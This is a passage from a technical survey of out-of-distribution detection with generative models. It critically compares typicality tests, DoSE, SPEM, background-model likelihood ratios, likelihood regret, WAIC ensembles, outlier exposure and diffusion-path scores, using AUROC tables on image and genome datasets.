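The typicality test's figures of 0.420 and 0.140 are the shares of two-image batches flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate, a much harsher measure than AUROC. But Serrà and colleagues list them in a table of AUROC values, next to 0.950 and 0.998 for their own score. Their own single-image version of the test, |log p(x) − average|, has an AUROC of 0.845 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

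Adding a second threshold makes the test less sensitive to OOD inputs with low log-likelihoods. To estimate the loss, suppose ID log-likelihoods follow a bell curve and OOD log-likelihoods follow the same curve shifted down by three standard deviations. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the one-sided rule puts its threshold 1.64 standard deviations below the ID mean and detects 91% of OOD inputs. The two-sided rule divides its false alarms equally between the tails, so its lower threshold moves to 1.96 standard deviations below the mean and it detects 85%. If the shift is upward instead, the one-sided rule detects practically nothing, while the two-sided rule still detects 85%. The two-sided rule is therefore a good choice when the direction of the shift is unknown, because it loses six percentage points in one case and gains 85 in the other.

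No threshold on the likelihood helps when the ID and OOD values overlap. Nalisnick and colleagues found this with Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where all the histograms peaked at nearly the same value. The average for each OOD set was closer to Ĥ than the average for CelebA's test images. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged only 1% of batches from notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, even with 25 images per batch. The two-sided score can also do worse than chance when the OOD likelihoods cluster more tightly around the ID mean than the ID likelihoods do, because the most "typical" inputs are then the OOD ones. In the single-image test by Serrà and colleagues, CelebA had an AUROC of 0.458 against CIFAR-10.

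A variant for flows measures how far the noise vector lies from the Gaussian's typical set, the shell of radius √n:

| ‖z‖ − √n |

This correction ignores the volume term and assumes that training turned the ID data into Gaussian noise. Osada and colleagues obtained 0.479 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with Glow, because SVHN images fall on the same shell as CIFAR-10 images.

### Checking the parts separately

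A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a Gaussian term and a volume term, and the sum can hide a difference that either term would reveal. Suppose ID images have a Gaussian term near −50 and a volume term near 20, for a total near −30. An OOD image with terms of −70 and 40 has the same total, so it passes both the log-likelihood threshold and the typicality test, although both terms are unusual.

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built their method, DoSE, around this observation. In physics, the density of states counts how many configurations of a system share a given value of some property, such as energy. DoSE does the same with numbers that a generative model produces. For Glow there are three: the log-likelihood, the Gaussian term and the volume term. For a VAE they used five, among them the reconstruction term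 and the KL term of its lower bound. The procedure computes each number Tⱼ for all training images and estimates its density q̂ⱼ by placing a small bump at every observed value and averaging the bumps. The score of a new input is

DoSE(x) = Σⱼ log q̂ⱼ(Tⱼ(x))

and the rule flags low values. The sum treats the statistics as independent, which they are not, since Glow's log-likelihood is exactly the sum of the other two. A second version rescales the statistics to remove their correlations and draws one boundary around all of them with a one-class support vector machine.

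DoSE applies the plain threshold rule to three statistics instead of 3,072 numbers. A density over three numbers is far easier to estimate, and the rule is optimal if the OOD inputs are spread evenly over the space of statistics. The typicality test corresponds to the special case of a single statistic, the log-likelihood, whose ID values are distributed symmetrically around one peak.

Morningstar and colleagues motivate the method with a bound on how often ID inputs fall outside the typical set of a fitted density q:

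P(|−log q(x) − H(ID)| > ε) ≤ [KL(ID‖q)² + Var(log q(x))] / ε²

Maximum-likelihood training reduces only the KL term, so the log-density can still vary widely across ID inputs. The bound applies only to false alarms, so a detector with a low bound could still miss every OOD input.

Their experiments give better support. The table compares scores computed from the same Glow models.

| ID → OOD | Plain likelihood | Typicality | DoSE, summed densities | DoSE, support vector machine |
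|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |

The second row is the overlapping case on which the typicality test failed. Nalisnick and colleagues had attributed that failure to a limitation of the models' likelihoods. The Gaussian and volume terms of the same model separate the two datasets well, so much of the information was in the model, and adding the terms together hid it. Every score stays close to chance on near-OOD photographs, and the plain likelihood still performs best on SVHN → CIFAR-10.

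DoSE separated mirrored CelebA faces from the original test faces with an AUROC of 0.945 or 0.985, depending on the version, while mirrored CIFAR-10 photographs scored about 0.50. Mirrored faces are still ordinary faces, so the statistics are unlikely to be picking up unfamiliar content. They may be picking up something else, perhaps a trace of how someone cropped or resized the images, which may also contribute to the scores in the CelebA row above.

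DoSE also depends on how the model was trained. It compares new inputs with statistics of the training images, so if the model has memorised those images, every new input looks atypical. Morningstar and colleagues found that both Glow and their VAEs memorised heavily without countermeasures, so they used strong weight penalties for Glow and a special training schedule for the VAEs. Someone who applies DoSE to an existing model can't change its training, and would do better to estimate the densities of these statistics on held-out ID data.

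Poorly chosen statistics do limited harm. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, adding 10,000 statistics of random noise lowered the AUROC by only about 1%. Statistics on which every OOD input looks perfectly typical do more harm, and about 80 of them were enough to lower it by the same amount. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) combines statistics differently, replacing each value with its rank among validation examples so that statistics on very different scales become comparable. It justifies combining them with Zhang and colleagues' theorem that no single score is best against every OOD distribution.

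### One flow, ten pairs

Papers that propose a correction tend to test it where the plain likelihood fails. Kim and Yoon ran several corrections on the same ResFlow models with five pairs of datasets, each in both directions. Their comparison uses the name "joint statistics" for the method of Osada and colleagues, which fits a Gaussian mixture to the Gaussian term and the compressed size. This method is related to DoSE, which the comparison leaves out. The complexity score uses PNG.

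| ID → OOD | Plain likelihood | Complexity | Typicality of log p(x) | Typicality of ‖z‖ | Joint statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.934 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.878 | 0.923 | 0.855 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.949 | 0.941 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.378 | 0.405 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.207 | 0.849 |
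| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.597 | 0.685 |
| MNIST → FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.969 | 0.006 | 0.992 |
| Average | 0.613 | 0.773 | 0.841 | 0.696 | 0.859 |

Every correction has a higher average than the plain likelihood, and joint statistics has the highest. (A likelihood ratio with a second model, covered in the next section, averages 0.694.) But the whole improvement comes from the three pairs in which SVHN is the OOD set. Over the other seven, the plain likelihood averages 0.866, ahead of joint statistics at 0.844, typicality of log p(x) at 0.813, complexity at 0.771 and typicality of ‖z‖ at 0.594. These results support correcting the likelihood when the OOD inputs are expected to be much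 simpler than the ID data, but give little reason to correct it for other OOD inputs.

A correction can make detection worse on a dataset pair where the plain likelihood worked, as happens with MNIST → FashionMNIST. The flow uses more bits for clothing than for digits, so the plain likelihood scores 0.979. PNG also uses more bits for clothing, and for most pairs of one digit and one clothing image, the difference is larger in PNG than in the flow. Subtracting the PNG bit count therefore reverses the order.

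The AUROC of 0.006 for ‖z‖ has another cause. It means that almost every clothing image lies closer to the radius √n than almost every MNIST digit does. The flow cannot have turned the digits, which are the ID data, into standard Gaussian noise, because they would then lie near that radius. Typicality of log p(x) compares each input with a measured average instead of a theoretical one, and it still reaches an AUROC of 0.969 on the same pair.

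All four corrections make detection worse on CIFAR-10 → CelebA. The plain likelihood is only slightly better than chance on this pair, with no inversion to correct, and the two-sided tests rate faces as more typical than CIFAR-10's own photographs. It is hard to say whether this generalises, because even the baseline for this pair varies widely between papers. With Glow, the plain likelihood reaches 0.514 in Kim and Yoon's experiments, 0.621 in Serrà and colleagues' and 0.914 in Morningstar and colleagues'. CelebA's photographs are larger than 32 × 32, so differences in cropping and resizing may explain some of the variation.

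Kim and Yoon repeated the comparison with Glow, and several corrections failed on different pairs.

| Correction and pair | ResFlow | Glow |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, MNIST → FashionMNIST | 0.341 | 0.971 |
| Complexity, SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.527 |
| Typicality of log p(x), CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.887 | 0.493 |
| Typicality of ‖z‖, MNIST → FashionMNIST | 0.006 | 0.904 |
| Joint statistics, CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.855 | 0.666 |

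On SVHN → CIFAR-10, Osada and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.08 for complexity, while Kim and Yoon report 0.53 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, typicality of log p(x) has an AUROC of 0.87 with Morningstar and colleagues' Glow and 0.49 with Kim and Yoon's, although both papers use the same formula and an architecture with the same name. A published AUROC for one of these corrections is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work with someone else's model.

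Joint statistics performs best. With Glow, it averages 0.884 over the ten pairs. Over the seven pairs without SVHN as the OOD set, it averages 0.899, compared with 0.853 for the plain likelihood. It fits a density to several numbers, so the ID data determine what counts as unusual, whereas the complexity score fixes the weight of file size in advance and the ‖z‖ test fixes the radius.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

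Kim and Yoon's method, semantic proportional entropy manipulation (SPEM), changes the input rather than the score. Adding noise only to the SVHN images had restored the correct ranking, but in practice the OOD inputs aren't labeled, so SPEM uses a second network to estimate which they are.

To prepare, the method trains a flow on the ID data as usual. It then runs every ID training image through ResNet-152, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, and caps unusually large features at the 90th percentile of their values on ID images, since extreme activations can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. Finally, it stores the resulting feature vectors.

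For a new input, SPEM computes the same features and finds the highest cosine similarity λ to any stored vector. It then adds Gaussian noise to the image, with standard deviation

σ = (1 − λ) · α

and takes the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image as the score. Low values are flagged in the ordinary way. With α = 0.4, an input with λ = 0.95 receives noise of 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about five of the 256 levels. At λ = 0.7 the noise is 0.12, or about 31 levels. The less an image resembles the ID data, the more its likelihood drops.

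On the ten pairs, SPEM averages 0.983 with ResFlow, never falling below 0.92, and 0.970 with Glow. No correction in the earlier table scores nearly as high. SPEM also uses information from a network trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, which the other corrections do not, so it is not computed from the same model in the way they are. Kim and Yoon accept this and name the plain likelihood on the same flow as the fair comparison.

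α needs some care as well. They chose 0.4 from a range where the AUROC on the evaluation pairs hardly changed, and used the same value for every pair with ResFlow. Because that range comes from the test data, a new user would need some other OOD set to find it.

### How much does the flow contribute?

Two controls in the paper suggest that the encoder accounts for nearly all of the detection performance. The first drops the flow and uses λ as the detection score. The second keeps the flow but removes the image from its input, leaving only Gaussian noise of strength (1 − λ) · α.

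| ID → OOD, ResFlow | Plain likelihood | SPEM | SPEM, noise only | Similarity λ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| Average of all ten pairs | 0.613 | 0.983 | 0.987 | 0.988 |

Similarity alone matches or beats SPEM on nine of the ten pairs. The exception is SVHN → CIFAR-100, where SPEM leads by 0.0003. Since λ doesn't depend on the flow, the same similarity scores can also be compared with the Glow results, where they match or beat SPEM on all ten pairs.

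Kim and Yoon find the noise-only result striking and take it as evidence that entropy, more than image content, governs how a flow ranks inputs. A simpler explanation is that the strength of the noise reveals λ. The length of a Gaussian noise vector in 3,072 dimensions is about σ√3072 and varies by only about 1.3% from draw to draw, while two images with λ = 0.95 and λ = 0.94 receive noise whose strength differs by 20%. A flow that gives weaker noise a higher likelihood will therefore rank the inputs almost exactly as λ does, with a little randomness added. The results fit this explanation, because the noise-only version doesn't beat similarity alone on any pair and usually trails it by less than 0.002. The experiment shows that ResFlow can rank noise by its strength, but not how it ranks photographs, because the inputs contain no photographs.

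The authors also compare SPEM with a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an input by its distance to the stored ID features. SPEM averages 0.983 and the nearest-neighbour detector 0.978. Most of the difference comes from CIFAR-100 → SVHN, where SPEM scores 0.936 and the nearest-neighbour detector 0.867. Without the cap on large features, SPEM falls to 0.847 on that pair, so its lead may come from the capped features rather than the likelihood.

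### The test with weakened similarity

Kim and Yoon reply that λ is nearly perfect on these datasets, so the flow can add almost nothing. To test a weaker λ, they replaced the real similarities with random numbers drawn from normal distributions, with mean 0.65 for ID images, mean 0.60 for OOD images, and standard deviation 0.05 for both. These random similarities alone give an AUROC of 0.76. Kim and Yoon then used them to set the noise, with α = 0.1, and scored the noisy images with ResFlow.

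| ID → OOD | Weakened similarity only | SPEM with weakened similarity | Plain likelihood, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.759 | 0.816 | 0.997 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-100 | 0.760 | 0.819 | 0.995 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.999 |

SPEM does outperform the similarity that controls it. The random λ contains no information about an individual image beyond the group it came from, so the gain must come from the flow. The last column, taken from the ten-pair comparison, shows that a poor similarity can make detection worse. SVHN is the ID set in all three pairs, and the plain likelihood separates the two sets in each pair almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. Adding noise controlled by a poor similarity lowered the AUROC to about 0.8, so a user with a weak encoder would have done much better without the noise.

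A second check, with real images and real similarities, uses MNIST as the ID data and fifteen kinds of damaged digits as OOD inputs. SPEM scores higher than similarity alone on nine kinds, with its largest gain on brightness changes (0.992 against 0.983). It scores lower on rescaled digits (0.768 against 0.788). Kim and Yoon attribute the pattern to entropy, because rotating, moving or rescaling a digit hardly changes the image's complexity.

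SPEM is meant for a user who doesn't know whether OOD inputs will be simpler or more complex than the ID data. For that user, the important case is a weak similarity on an inverted pair such as CIFAR-10 → SVHN, where the flow assigns higher likelihood to the OOD inputs. The weakened-similarity test doesn't include this case, because it covers only pairs that the flow already ranked correctly.

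## Do extra models and extra training justify their cost?

The best possible detection score depends on the density of the OOD inputs, which can't be estimated from ID data alone. The best-known methods that train extra models, or train one model differently, mostly substitute a guess for that density, and they differ in the extra resources they need.

| Method | Extra training | Work per input | Extra data |
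|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio with a background model | One more model | Two evaluations | Some OOD data for tuning |
| Likelihood regret | None | Two evaluations and an optimisation | None |
| WAIC ensemble | Usually four more models | Five evaluations | None |
| Outlier exposure | A second loss during training | One evaluation | A large set of outliers |

### A second model for the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, addressed a medical problem in which a classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments encounters many species absent from its training data. By some estimates, 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to undescribed bacteria. The researchers trained an autoregressive model on 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on sixty classes discovered after 2016. The plain likelihood reached an AUROC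 of only 0.626. It depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria.

Their remedy treats an input as a background part x_B, such as overall letter frequencies, and a semantic part x_S, the patterns specific to the known classes. If the two are independent, log p(x) = log p(x_B) + log p(x_S). Nobody has to separate them by hand. Instead, a second model p₀ with the same architecture trains on damaged copies of the ID data, in which each letter has a probability μ of turning into a different one. At μ = 0.1, a pattern of ten letters survives intact in about 35% of copies, and at μ = 0.2 in about 11%, while the general statistics change much less. The score is

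LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)

and the rule flags low values. The background terms cancel if both models have learned the background equally well. Suppose a fragment from a known class gets −335 from the main model and −341 from the background model, and a fragment from an unknown class gets −325 and −326. The plain likelihood ranks the unknown fragment as more familiar, but the ratios are 6 and 1, which restores the right order.

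On the genomes, the ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755, compared with 0.695 for an ensemble of twenty classifiers, which needs class labels. With PixelCNN++, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Ren and colleagues chose μ and a weight penalty using other OOD data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, though they report that simulated OOD data can also be used to tune μ.

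The method uses damaged ID data as its guess at p_OOD in the optimal ratio. That guess can't be the whole reason for the method's success. If it were, a classifier trained to tell ID data from damaged copies should do about as well, since an ideal one ranks inputs by the same ratio. Ren and colleagues tried such a classifier, and it scored 0.455 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, where the ratio scored 0.994. The guess is also a strange one, since handwritten digits do not look like clothing with noise on it. A likelier reason is that two networks of the same design assign too high a likelihood to the same simple images, and subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removes the shared error.

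Schirrmeister and colleagues trained the background model on 80 million small web images instead of damaged copies of the ID images, so one background model can serve many ID datasets. Over nine pairs of datasets, Glow's plain likelihood had an average detection score of 0.613. Subtracting the log-likelihood of a background Glow raised this to 0.857, but subtracting that of a background PixelCNN++ trained on the same images lowered it to 0.532. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the score was 0.939 with the Glow background and 0.166 with the PixelCNN++ background. PixelCNN++ encodes CIFAR photographs much more efficiently than Glow does, but its advantage is smaller on SVHN's house numbers, so subtracting its log-likelihood lowered the scores of the ID photographs more.

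The matched version also did not lower the score where the plain likelihood already worked. With SVHN as the ID data, it scored 1.000 against CIFAR-10, compared with 0.983 for the plain likelihood and 0.744 for a correction based on PNG file size. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it scored 0.668, up from 0.517.

Ratios based on damaged copies have done less well in later comparisons. In Kim and Yoon's ten-pair test with ResFlow, such a ratio did somewhat better on average than the plain likelihood but worse than the complexity score, which requires no second model.

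### Refitting the model to one input

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) found in *Likelihood Regret* that the background ratio performs poorly on VAEs, scoring 0.265 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A VAE compresses the image into a short vector and loses much of the fine detail, which they argue leaves too little contrast between the two models.

Their alternative, likelihood regret, needs no second model. The method keeps the VAE's decoder fixed and optimises the encoder for a single input to raise the lower bound on log p(x). The regret is the amount by which the bound improves, and the method flags inputs with large values. Training has already brought the encoder's output close to the best available for familiar inputs, so they have little left to gain, while the gain should be larger for unfamiliar ones.

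Xiao and colleagues interpret the regret as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, but the algebra suggests another reading. For any distribution q over the short vector z, the bound equals log p(x) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x)). The decoder is the same before and after, so log p(x) cancels:

regret(x) = KL(q_encoder ‖ p(z | x)) − min_q KL(q ‖ p(z | x))

with the minimum over the Gaussians that the encoder can output. The score therefore measures how badly the encoder handles x, which is a different thing from how probable x is. In practice the researchers estimate both likelihoods from several random samples of z. With enough samples, both estimates would approach the same log p(x) and the regret would shrink towards zero. The implicit guess is that OOD inputs are those for which the encoder works poorly.

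As a detector on VAEs, it did well. LSUN in the table is a collection of photographs of rooms and buildings.

| ID → OOD, VAE | Plain likelihood | Complexity (PNG) | Background ratio | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.201 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.714 |
| CIFAR-10 → LSUN | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.691 |
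| CIFAR-10 → random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.994 |

The regret is the only one of the four scores that never falls below 0.69, though it is not the best in every row. The optimisation must change only the encoder. When Xiao and colleagues let it change the decoder as well, the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST fell to 0.124, because a decoder that can also change can fit any single image, familiar or not. This restriction also limits the method to models with this kind of bottleneck, which Glow lacks.

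The extra computation happens at test time, when each input takes two likelihood estimates and a series of gradient steps. Xiao and colleagues measured less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as one of their likelihood estimates, and consider this acceptable. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, timed it at about 2.5 images per second on a single graphics card, or over an hour for 10,000 images.

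The paper's own score, ROSE, estimates how much the trained weights would have to change to fit the input, using one gradient computation and precomputed statistics. It processed about 110 images per second. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 0.918 on a mixture of OOD datasets, compared with 0.913 for likelihood regret. Refitting the encoder, as likelihood regret does, therefore gave no better detection than a single gradient, at least on average.

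### The spread of five likelihoods

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained five copies of a generative model on the same data from different random starting weights. They scored inputs with the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which statisticians use to estimate how well a model will fit new data:

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

Both are taken across the five models, and the rule flags low values. Near the training data, all five have to assign similar densities because they fitted the same examples. Far from the data, training constrains the density less, so it depends more on the random initialization and the models should disagree. Unlike a background model, the ensemble does not explicitly represent OOD data. The method assumes that OOD inputs lie where training left the density undetermined.

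With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.075 to 1.000, and against CelebA from 0.756 to 0.997. This surprised the authors, who had fitted ensembles of Gaussians to samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian and found that WAIC, like the likelihood, is highest at the centre, where samples almost never fall. This suggested that WAIC should not catch inputs whose likelihood is too high. Their explanation is that SVHN's likelihoods are very sensitive to how each Glow happened to train.

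Any improvement from WAIC has to come from its variance term, since Nalisnick and colleagues had found that averaging the likelihoods of five Glows changes almost nothing. A variance has squared units, so its weight in the formula depends on the units of the log-likelihood. In Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment, SVHN's average advantage was about 2,290 nats. To cancel it, the variance on SVHN has to exceed the variance on CIFAR-10 by 2,290, which requires a standard deviation of at least 48 nats on SVHN. That is only about 0.02 BPD, a small difference between training runs. If WAIC were computed in BPD instead, the same spread would subtract 0.0005 from a gap of about 1.07 and leave the ranking unchanged. WAIC was derived for natural logarithms, so using nats is not arbitrary, but the derivation does not show that the resulting weight is right for detecting OOD images.

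Others have not matched the original results on different models. Ren and colleagues computed WAIC from five PixelCNN++ models trained on FashionMNIST and got 0.221 against MNIST, which is better than the single model's 0.089 but still worse than chance. On the genomes, five models scored 0.628 and one model scored 0.626. Choi, Jang and Alemi themselves found almost no gain on credit-card fraud, where the ensemble scored 0.947 and a single VAE scored 0.946. That is a small gain for five times the training and five times the computation per input.

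Shared errors may explain some of these disappointing results, because an ensemble only reveals errors that vary between training runs. Schirrmeister and colleagues showed that Glow models trained on entirely different image collections rank images almost identically, so five Glows trained on the same collection can easily produce the same wrong ranking.

More data could weaken the signal further. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that uncertainty about a model's parameters vanishes with unlimited ID data, although OOD inputs still exist. In its experiment with a probabilistic linear classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, the uncertainty shrank as the training set grew, and detection got worse, approaching that of a single classifier. For generative ensembles, the argument applies most clearly to OOD inputs with positive density under the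 ID distribution, such as blurred photographs. With enough data, all five models would assign those inputs the same likelihood, and WAIC would reduce to the plain likelihood. Where the ID density is zero, the models' likelihoods could still differ, because the data barely constrain how each model spreads a tiny error over that region.

### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure puts the guess into the model itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train a network on ID data and a large auxiliary set of outliers together, in the hope that it will learn to reject other unfamiliar inputs too. For a density model, they add a margin loss, which in its usual form takes an ID image x and an outlier x′ and charges

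max(0, m + log p(x′) − log p(x))

The penalty is zero when the outlier's log-likelihood is at least m below the ID image's. At test time, the detector is again the plain threshold rule, which needs only one model and one evaluation.

Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the margin with a smoother loss based on their background model p₀:

−λ · log σ((log p₀(x′) − log p(x′)) / T)

where σ is the logistic function, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and λ and T set the strength and sharpness of the penalty. The loss is large when the main model gives a web image a higher likelihood than the background model does. They compared the losses on Glow trained on CIFAR-10, still using the plain likelihood as the detection score.

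| OOD set | Ordinary training | Margin loss | Schirrmeister and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.842 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.723 | 0.849 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.820 | 0.949 |

The CIFAR-100 row stands out because the corrections computed from a single flow stayed near chance on that pair. But some of the gain may come from overlap. CIFAR-100's photographs came from the same collection of 80 million web images as the outliers, so the outliers probably included similar animals and objects even if they excluded the test images. Hendrycks and colleagues later prepared a smaller replacement set of 300,000 images, removing images of the CIFAR classes, images of the scene types in two test collections, and images with divisive metadata. Such filtering makes a test fairer, but people have to curate the data to get good outliers.

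After training with an outlier loss, the density no longer estimates p_ID, which can help detection. The 2025 paper illustrates this with the earlier pair of normal distributions, where ID inputs have mean 0 and OOD inputs have mean 2, and a model with an adjustable mean. With mean 0, the model fits the ID data exactly and has an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's mean to the left worsens the fit but raises the AUROC, up to the optimum of 0.92, because the model then ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie, as the true ratio does.

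The same paper reports mixed results for classifiers also trained this way. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without a set of natural photographs as outliers. Exposure to the outliers improved detection on most datasets with new kinds of object, but not on MNIST. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images, and by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, because the network had learned to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of inputs. A separate density model would not change the classifier's accuracy, but it might still reject altered images that the classifier could have handled.

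Another of their experiments shows that the benefit can be narrow. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "OOD" class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble the training outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### What a wrong guess costs

The one-dimensional example also shows the risk of guessing where the outliers will be. The unmodified density has an AUROC of 0.86 whether the outliers lie around 2 or around −2. Moving the model's mean far to the left to catch outliers around 2 raises the AUROC to 0.92 if they do lie there, but lowers it to 0.08 if they lie around −2.

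Choi, Yoon and colleagues found swings of this size on images. They count the background ratio as a kind of outlier exposure because its second model trains on perturbed data that stand in for outliers. Using VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, they built one ratio with a second model trained on copies of the images with random noise and another with a second model trained on blurred copies. They then tested both ratios on CelebA faces at different brightness levels.

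| Perturbation for the background model | Brightness 0.2× | 0.6× | 1× | 1.4× | 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.010 | 0.205 | 0.333 | 0.721 | 0.870 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.941 | 0.657 | 0.458 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

The faces are equally out-of-distribution for CIFAR-10 in every column. One version fails on dark faces and the other on bright ones, so a user would have to know the lighting of the OOD images before choosing the perturbation. The paper's own score stayed between 0.774 and 0.976 on these faces, but it does poorly elsewhere, for example 0.526 with the same kind of VAE against LSUN.

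The background ratio also failed with Glow. Trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.002 against MNIST and 0.001 against images of one constant colour. A plausible cause is the use of noisy ID data as a stand-in for p_OOD. A background model trained on noisy copies gives a very low likelihood to a smooth image, while the main model gives it a very high one, so the ratio ranks smooth images as the most in-distribution. For such images, a uniform density would be a better stand-in, because it would leave the main model's inverted ranking unchanged instead of making it worse.

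Defenders of these methods can answer that using the plain likelihood also involves a guess about OOD data, that it looks like uniform noise. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that learning to tell photographs from uniform noise is unlikely to help much with photographs of other things. A background of real images is a more reasonable guess, and an experiment on brain scans by Schirrmeister and colleagues suggests that the gain grows as the guess gets closer to the actual OOD data. They treated one type of MRI scan as ID and three others as OOD. The plain likelihood scored 0.533, a ratio with the web-image model 0.683, and a ratio with a model trained on all four types 0.783. The last score required training on the OOD types, which a hospital can do only for the types of scan it already expects.

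The reply is convincing for broad collections of real data. It is much less convincing for perturbed copies, which may differ from the ID data in ways unrelated to the outliers that turn up. But someone with a broad collection may not need a density model. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that a plain classifier trained to separate ID images from the collection detects OOD inputs about as well as a ratio of two generative models and is easier to train. When such a classifier shares its network with an ordinary image classifier, it performs about as well as outlier exposure.

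## Do scores that leave the likelihood behind do better?

Nearly every score so far starts from log p(x) or one of its terms. A diffusion model also computes a guess at the clean image for every noise level, a path from the image to pure noise, and the activations inside the network at each step. Researchers have built detection scores from all of these. In recent comparisons, the best of them beat the plain likelihood by a wide margin, although the comparisons have problems.

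### Adding noise and removing it

In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2022) add noise to an input at several levels and measure how closely a diffusion model restores the original. A model trained on faces should restore faces well and house numbers badly. The model can restore almost any image after a little noise, but after heavy noise it has to fill in the image from what it learned about ID data. The method combines the errors from all levels, so users don't have to find a single right one.

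According to *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023), the error combines squared pixel differences with LPIPS, which compares an image network's deep features for the two pictures. Part of the information may therefore come from that network rather than from the diffusion model. A related method, LMD, hides part of the image instead of adding noise and uses the diffusion model to fill it in.

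### The shape of the path to noise

On the probability-flow path from an image to Gaussian noise, the network's noise estimate ε(xₜ, t) determines how fast the path moves. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, measure this rate of change and also the path's curvature, for which they subtract successive noise estimates. Their method, DiffPath, comes in two versions. DiffPath-1D uses only the curvature:

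√( Σₜ ‖∂ₜ ε(xₜ, t)‖² )

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, curvature gave an AUROC of 0.965 and rate of change gave 0.856, both using a model trained on ImageNet. The likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gave an AUROC of 0.091.

DiffPath-1D scores each image by a single length, which doesn't capture direction. A photograph and its negative follow mirror-image paths, so DiffPath-1D does no better than chance at separating them, with an AUROC of exactly 0.500. DiffPath-6D instead uses the sums of the first, second and third powers of ε and of ∂ₜε. The odd powers keep the sign, which raises the AUROC on negatives to 0.994.

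Both versions of DiffPath compute their statistics for the ID training images, fit a density to them, and flag inputs where that density is low, so neither assumes that unfamiliar images have especially high or low values. DiffPath therefore still thresholds a likelihood, but of one or six numbers instead of thousands of pixel values, much as the density-of-states method does.

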